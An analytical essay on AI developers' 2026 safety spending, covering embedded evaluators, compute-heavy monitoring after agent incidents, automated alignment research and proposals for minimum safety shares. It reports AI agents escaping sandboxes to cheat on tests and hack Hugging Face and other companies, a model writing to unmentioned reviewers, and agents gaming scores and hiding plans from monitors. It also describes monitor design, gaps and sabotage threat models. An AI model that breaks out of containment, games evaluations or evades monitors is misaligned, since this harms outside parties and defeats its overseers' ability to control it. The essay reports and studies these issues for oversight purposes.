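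In October, Anthropic acted on its promise by admitting six METR researchers. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

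Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may publish without the company's approval. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, which does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish the results.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. One is Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Another is Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

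| Evaluator | Team or period | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools close to those of risk staff, and open conversation with employees | Anthropic may request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, code, data and training results, and employees whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
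| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records | OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

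The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these terms. According to Transformer, OpenAI described the model behind the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. If Transluce found a similar problem in a similar model, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

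Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or some record of the gap before publishing this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how redactions weaken its conclusions.

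OpenAI's plans with METR are less settled. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it intends to let METR look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR would set its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

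The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for this work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen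 its relationships with them over time. Its head of assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the evaluators would get access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four organisations good choices, but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. He is right, judging by the published terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. According to Mowshowitz, the announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. The agreements could still lead to more, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

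Anthropic's new terms are better, but no report has come out under them yet, so it isn't clear whether the narrower categories of what it can redact will leave more of the evidence in place. METR's November report on the company's pace came out of an earlier arrangement, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the work on that report had begun well before the embedded evaluators started and was separate from theirs.

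### Protected time, strong models and the power to delay

Testing at OpenAI in early 2025 looks like overhead if we judge it by whether its budget was fixed in advance. If the Financial Times' sources are right, testers had whatever time the launch schedule left them. The 2026 agreements are an improvement, because outsiders can check a commitment of four months for six people. But they don't guarantee in-house testers a minimum number of days with each new model, so a developer could keep every promise to its embedded evaluators while its own staff still had to rush.

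Outside evaluators now have much better access to the strongest models. Apollo and Transluce will both see models that OpenAI has not released, and METR's researchers at Anthropic have tools similar to those of the company's risk staff. Access to people varies more, since Apollo has to rely on employees OpenAI has approved.

Outside evaluators have little formal power over decisions. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but it can't delay a release under its published terms. Developers sometimes act on outsiders' findings. OpenAI worked with CAISI to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which cost much less than postponing a model.

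Even an evaluator with excellent access can report too late to influence a developer's decisions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined a private version of the company's August report and other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15. An evaluator already working inside the company in July could have raised this doubt while Anthropic was still deciding how to treat those models.

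## Monitoring and staff moves after the 2026 agent incidents

When OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it immediately stopped some of its research. It now requires monitoring for its riskiest work, and this monitoring takes a lot of compute. Anthropic also paused some training, but it had begun its largest transfer of staff to security in April, months before it discovered that Claude had broken into outside systems.

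Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and related software. On July 16 it disclosed that it had come under a cyberattack carried out without human direction. Days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, a recently released model, and of a stronger unreleased one. It had removed their guardrails and confined them to a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Without being instructed to, the models broke out to cheat on a test and also hacked other companies.

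At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the models its own staff used and on large reinforcement learning runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did not monitor all other runs in which a model could use tools. The July test was an evaluation, so it fell outside both priorities. The company took several days to notice the escape, so any monitor that was running failed to alert anyone in time.

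Anthropic had a similar gap. It concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier work on monitoring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Both companies had therefore paid less attention to tests in which they had deliberately switched off a model's safeguards.

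### What OpenAI's 20 percent measures

On August 18, OpenAI said its new monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". At that rate, if running a model through a set of tests takes 1,000 chip-hours, monitoring it takes about 200 more. OpenAI added that the percentage varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads.

The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. On August 7, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. A model is "Critical" in OpenAI's terms if it can invent and carry out attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI left open whether the extension would include customers' use after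 Astra's release in September. Including it would add a great deal of traffic to monitor.

Much of a developer's compute falls outside the requirement. In the first stage of training, for example, a model learns to predict text and has no tools to misuse. Even a reinforcement learning run is only partly inference, because adjusting the weights takes compute too. If the model's attempts at tasks take 70 percent of the run's compute, monitoring them adds 14 percent to the compute the run needs.

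eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly describes the overhead as relative to the monitored work, but goes on to write of dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to it. Even if every chip in a cluster ran monitored inference or the monitoring itself, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units, or a sixth. The figure also has nothing to do with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent.

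The system's small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. A workload that triggers many false alarms, as a hacking test might, probably takes more compute to monitor than average. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra seems to write out less of its reasoning. This may make reading a model's reasoning less useful, but it doesn't affect detectors that inspect internal activity, because they don't depend on what the model writes.

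If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI called the 20 percent a current estimate and promised more detail later. In October it said it had strengthened its monitoring, but press accounts of that update don't give a new percentage. The figure is best treated as an August estimate for a system that has since changed.

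### Adding monitoring to a fixed budget

The invented developer described earlier has $10 billion of compute, of which $6 billion goes to research and development, including $300 million for safety experiments. Suppose another $1.5 billion of the research compute runs models in ways that need monitoring. Monitoring at 20 percent of that amount would cost $300 million, as much as all the safety experiments. If the developer can't get more chips, it has to take the compute for monitoring from other work.

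| Where the compute comes from | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|
| The monitored work | A sixth of it: $1.25 billion of work remains, with $250 million of monitoring |
| All other research, in proportion | $300 million of $4.5 billion, including $20 million of safety experiments |
| Customers | $300 million of $4 billion, or 7.5 percent of the compute that serves them |
| Safety experiments | All $300 million |

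If a developer takes compute for monitoring proportionally from all its other research and counts monitoring as safety work, the safety share of its research compute nearly doubles, from 5 to 9.7 percent. But it does slightly less research into making models safer. Unless a published safety share lists monitoring separately, a company that cut its safety research could therefore appear to have doubled it.

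The cost of monitoring also grows as agents do more of the research. If the monitored work doubled to $3 billion and the rate stayed at 20 percent, monitoring would cost $600 million, a tenth of all research compute.

### What stopped and what has restarted

OpenAI first paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. On August 7 it also slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

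| Developer | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Some resumed under new controls; many research workloads were still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on August 28 |
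| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Resumed on October 1, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests of unreleased models, by its own staff and by outsiders | Both running again by August 31 |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Most training resumed after several weeks; some environments were still paused on August 31 |

The August 28 date comes from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. The September pause followed a new incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

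OpenAI used the September pause to test its own defences by having teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the work also benefited outsiders.

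The two-week pause and the 11-day pause lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 percent of a year. If the paused work normally used 30 percent of research compute, and its chips sat idle throughout, OpenAI lost about 2 percent of a year's research compute. The loss may well have been smaller, because OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations in August and could have moved chips to other uses. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how many chips or hours were involved.

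### Anthropic moved its engineers in April

Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer as part of the company's response to the summer incidents. But Anthropic says the effort began in early April and most teams had finished by early summer. It gives other reasons for the move: its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its own use of agents had outgrown the usual ways of controlling access, and it was adding infrastructure too quickly for a security team of fixed size to keep up.

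The transfer involved more people than the 119 safety staff whom Glass.ai counted at Anthropic, a number the company disputes. If the engineers stayed for two to three months on average, they did 25 to 38 person-years of work. Some of that was reliability work, which is mostly about keeping Claude available to customers rather than safety. Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job, which made it harder for managers to call people back early for a product launch.

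Anthropic's transfer of many staff to security is unusual evidence that a developer will make such a move before a public failure forces it to. It also shows the limits of doing so, because the teams tightened Anthropic's own systems, while the breaches happened in a test environment that someone else ran.

### From a billion decisions to 50 cases

Anthropic's figures for August show that few of its agents' actions reach a person. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total and nearly 700 a day.

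A separate system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts. That implies very roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see at most about one in a million. If the total number of decisions was close to 1 billion, there would be fewer than five per transcript. That seems low for agents that work for hours, so the two monitors may not cover the same activity.

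People could not do much more of this reading. Reviewing the 100,000 flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take more than 200 full-time reviewers a week, while reviewing 50 cases at two hours each takes two or three. Automated monitoring uses compute in place of most of these reviewers, so a system covering 30,000 agents may not show up in a count of safety staff.

Fifty cases a week could mean that the agents rarely do anything alarming, that reviewers only have time for that many, or that the monitors are missing things. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate by planting transcripts of known bad behaviour and counting how many reach a reviewer, but neither Mint nor Business Today reports one.

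METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past actions and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

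Sending a case to a person doesn't guarantee a fix, either. When Anthropic's automated tools flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Overhead with the power to stop a run

Monitoring has more power over training than any other safety work described so far. Under OpenAI's rule, staff are supposed to stop a run after an alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to prove that the run is dangerous, which settles in advance the kind of dispute over unprovable doubts that Jan Leike worried about in 2023. Monitoring's compute budget is also better protected than Superalignment's was, because a run that must have monitoring can't go ahead without the compute for it.

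But developers also have good reason to reduce spending on monitoring. If the hypothetical developer cut the overhead from 20 to 10 percent, it would save $150 million. It could do this by building better detectors or by having its detectors check less, and outsiders could not tell which from the percentage alone. Catching a model misbehaving also doesn't make the model safer. A monitor that stops an agent from leaving its sandbox has to stop it again the next time, unless somebody works out why the agent tried to leave and changes how the company trains it.

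Anthropic has done some of that work. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had apparently learned to write for whoever was scoring it. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments that had produced the habit.

A larger problem emerged in the spring, when Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. An environment is a task plus a way to score the model's attempt, and a badly built one may reward cheating. In April, the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults. It put these back into use only after staff had fixed them.

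In an experiment, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real but faulty environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated hacking tests, where another language model played the part of the computer systems, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

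The experiment supports the idea that rewarding cheating in training can make a model more willing to do harm elsewhere. It doesn't prove that faulty environments caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic offers them only as a partial explanation. The company had found some of the 80 environments by monitoring earlier training runs, so alarms that would otherwise only have used up resources became research material.

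If developers train a model by taking away reward every time a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the bad behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its reinforcement learning environments to avoid creating this incentive. Fixing the environment that rewarded the bad behaviour is safer than penalising the model for being caught, but it takes researchers more time.

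Monitoring seems to be overhead unless a developer also pays people to trace alarms to their causes. OpenAI's 20 percent figure covers compute for monitoring models, but the company has given no matching figure for learning from what the monitors catch.

### Who gave up the compute

OpenAI says it will not charge customers for the monitoring, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). That does not show where the chips came from, since a company can take capacity from customers without raising prices. OpenAI's complaint about delays to frontier research suggests that capability work lost the most capacity. The company also moved safety and alignment workloads to its new secure environments first, so they probably restarted before other work.

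The July pause probably disrupted safety research too, because it applied to any research run in which a frontier model could execute code, and many alignment experiments require that. It is unknown whether safety teams later had to give up compute for monitoring. OpenAI hasn't published what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't convert the 20 percent into a sum of money.

At Anthropic, most of the known disruption affected product and capability teams, and customers waited longer for new features. But the company also let security work take priority over research where necessary, and did not say whether this included safety research.

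None of this seems to have slowed Anthropic much. Constantin reports that the company said in August it did not need to slow down, although it later disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks that summer. METR's November finding of a doubled pace also suggests little slowdown, but it covers a much longer period than the pauses, so it can't isolate their effect. With its compute spending growing so fast, Anthropic could also assign new chips to monitoring without taking existing ones from other teams, though each team would get fewer new chips.

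## AI systems as safety researchers

Developers have also begun to use models to do safety research, which changes what a given amount of compute can achieve. Suppose a safety team has 20 researchers, each able to run and interpret five experiments at a time. The team can use only enough compute for 100 experiments at once, and would have to hire to do more. If a model can propose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, the developer can use extra compute to do more research without hiring. A small safety staff then no longer limits how much work gets done, and the division of compute matters more.

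Jan Leike, who had planned to do this with OpenAI's Superalignment team, later co-wrote a paper at Anthropic that tested the idea on a small scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

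At that price, the roughly $30 million that Anthropic's safety compute may have cost in one July week would keep about 8,000 agents working around the clock. This comparison is only illustrative, because the agents experimented on tiny models, and experiments on a model like Claude cost far more. The results also transferred unevenly. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and the second best made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

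### Ten failures to fix

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that trains away safety failures with little human help. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce, one at a time.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
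| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it internally treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
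| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of a goal but not the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each picked a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip and submitted the model for scoring. The agents shared their results and code. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on test questions, and another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce these rules.

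A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. The program also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

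According to a summary by Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the original model in almost all comparisons using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. But agents that worked against only one test did not find fixes that generalised, so somebody has to provide several good tests first.

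This work took little money or compute. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per failure, not counting the chips for training and scoring. Across all runs, the agents wrote up 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, training them all would take about 800 chip-hours, or less than five weeks on one chip. The study shows that a little compute can produce useful safety work, but it gives little evidence of what a hundred times as much would produce.

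### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and his co-authors also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, for up to eight hours each. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

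The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, which favours lucky results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen the score might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the result as a direct comparison, and so does Anthropic, which sees it more as evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

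Anthropic's most striking figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. On deception, it reports that the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 percent. The company also writes that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the best human proposal closed between 60 and 70 percent.

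The last experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct the ten failures in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. It needed about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic says is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. I think this overstates the gain, because the checkpoint had already received some alignment training and the production procedure must address more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 was also optimising its results on Petri, which had served as an independent test in the main experiment.

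### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for model use and a separate budget for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work.

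The agents did all the engineering, although most of the colleagues whom Kirgis's team had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with ideas similar to the original authors', then abandoned the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats but did not change the design. Viet Nguyen, one of the human reviewers, called it "a huge leap" for an agent to conclude that no usable signal existed after trying a few without success.

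Both agents left more than half of their credits unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use what remained. A developer that doubled such an agent's budget might therefore get no more research from it.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the cause was probably not specific to one model. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some newer models.

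### Scores and judgement

The difference between the two studies fits the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Writing working code for an experiment and raising a model's score on a fixed sycophancy test are both crisp tasks.

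Fuzzy tasks have no clear standard for success, so someone has to judge whether a good result on an honesty test means that a model will be honest in use, which research direction deserves more compute, and whether mixed evidence is enough to justify releasing a model. Even automated testing for bad behaviour involves choices about what to look for and how to interpret the results.

Fixing sycophancy therefore has a crisp part, improving the score, and a fuzzy part, deciding whether the score measures the right thing. The August study automated only the crisp part. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version dropped "objective" from that claim and "Reliably" from the title. This seems right to me, since fallible people choose the benchmarks.

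### The case for moving compute, and the same models at work on capabilities

Wen and colleagues argue that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to work on them. Agents could take over the well-specified problems and free people for the vaguer ones. They write that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of research into hours. Anthropic adds that the sheer number of ideas might make up for the agents' lack of research taste, a sense of which ideas are likely to work. The think tank IFP proposes incentives to move resources to work such as safety research if automated AI research crosses specified risk thresholds.

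The first reply is that the same models speed up capability research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a standard task in which Claude speeds up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The software that organises the agents is also easy to adapt, since a developer could replace the safety tests with programming tests and keep the rest.

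Capability research may benefit more from automation because more of it has clearly measurable results. A developer can train a model, measure its programming ability and try again, but it can't safely test whether a model is dangerous by releasing it. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats automation's relative effect on safety and capabilities as an open question and proposes metrics for tracking it.

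This reply is not a reason to avoid automating safety research, since a safety team without agents would fall even further behind. But safety may need a larger share of the compute that agents run on just to keep pace. Mint reported that safety's share of that compute at Anthropic was about 12 percent in July.

### How review time limits the gain

A second reply is that people must still check what the agents produce. Suppose each agent produces one result a week, a proper check takes four hours, and ten safety researchers each spend 20 hours a week reviewing. The team can then check 50 results a week, however many agents it runs. At $22 an hour, an agent working around the clock costs about $3,700 a week, so each agent beyond the fiftieth adds that expense without increasing the number of checked results.

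| Agents | Results per week | Results checked | Cost of the agents | Cost per checked result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | $92,000 | $3,700 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | $185,000 | $3,700 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | $1.85 million | $37,000 |

Going from 50 to 500 agents raises costs by nearly $1.7 million a week without increasing the number of results that get checked. To check more, the team has to hire reviewers or shorten the reviews. If it shortens reviews only by hurrying, it will miss more mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues warn.

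If people use a trustworthy score to pick the best of every 150 attempts and check only that one, the same 200 hours are enough for 7,500 attempts, so each of the 500 agents could make 15 per week. Fuzzy tasks have no such score, so the team can still handle only 50 attempts. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

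A developer that moves a lot of compute to automated safety research also needs more people who can build tests and judge results, so headcount still matters even though the work is different.

### Cheating, honest mistakes and sabotage

The third reply is that the agents may do the work badly in ways their reviewers don't notice. In the April experiment, some agents skipped the weak supervisor and used the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which was usually correct. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but they caught and disqualified the entries.

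In the August study, the monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a test or hid a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. But the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may overlook the kinds of error it makes itself.

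Bowkis and his co-authors think automated alignment could fail even if no agent intends harm. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't spot. Copies of one model also share blind spots. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance is 20 percent. A developer that treated the studies as independent would then be far too confident in their results.

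Such a mistake could carry over from one generation of models to the next. Under the kind of plan Joshua Clymer described in 2025, each generation helps establish that the next is safe, and the next then takes over the work. Iteration normally corrects errors in science, but here the developer might discover its error only after deploying a misaligned model. An early model that was deliberately working against its developers could also sabotage the research on its successors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

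Bowkis and his co-authors suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team, helped by agents, tries to find them. The proportion of errors the second team misses would give a developer some idea of how much automated research its reviewers can handle.

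## Proposals and rules on the resources owed to safety

In 2023 a group of prominent researchers called for a third of research budgets to go to safety. A 2026 plan would require a quarter of all compute to go to safety, roughly six or seven times the share that Anthropic's July estimate implies. No American or European rule appears to set such a minimum. The closest is a European code of practice under which developers promise "appropriate" resources.

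### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Science published the final version in May 2024. Anca Dragan, one of the 25 authors, joined Google DeepMind after they wrote it.

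The paper argues that training bigger models with more compute can make them more capable, but won't solve problems such as how to supervise a model that gives false but convincing answers. Those problems need their own research, and the paper cites estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. It also argues that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

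These are good reasons for companies to spend much more than they were, but they don't explain why the share should be one third. The paper describes that amount as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, so the figure seems to reflect a judgement that safety and capabilities deserve similar weight.

The proposed third is a share of money, so a company could meet it with salaries and grants as well as chips. Besides alignment, interpretability and evaluation, the proposal covers reducing bias and building defences against AI-assisted attacks on society. A company could therefore count projects towards the third that a figure like Anthropic's 6 percent would exclude.

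### Minimum shares for customers and for safety

The most detailed plan for fixed shares is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in 2026. It came a week after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. One of the plan's four options would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The group offers these numbers as examples, but it is confident that strict limits would be right by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts place that between 2027 and 2030.

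Leaving 5 percent of compute for capability research would be a bigger change than giving 25 percent to safety. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If 6 percent of that went to safety, about 56 percent of the total went to other research. Cutting that share to 5 percent of the total would remove more than nine tenths of it. The plan is mainly a way to slow capability research, and safety research would receive some of the freed chips.

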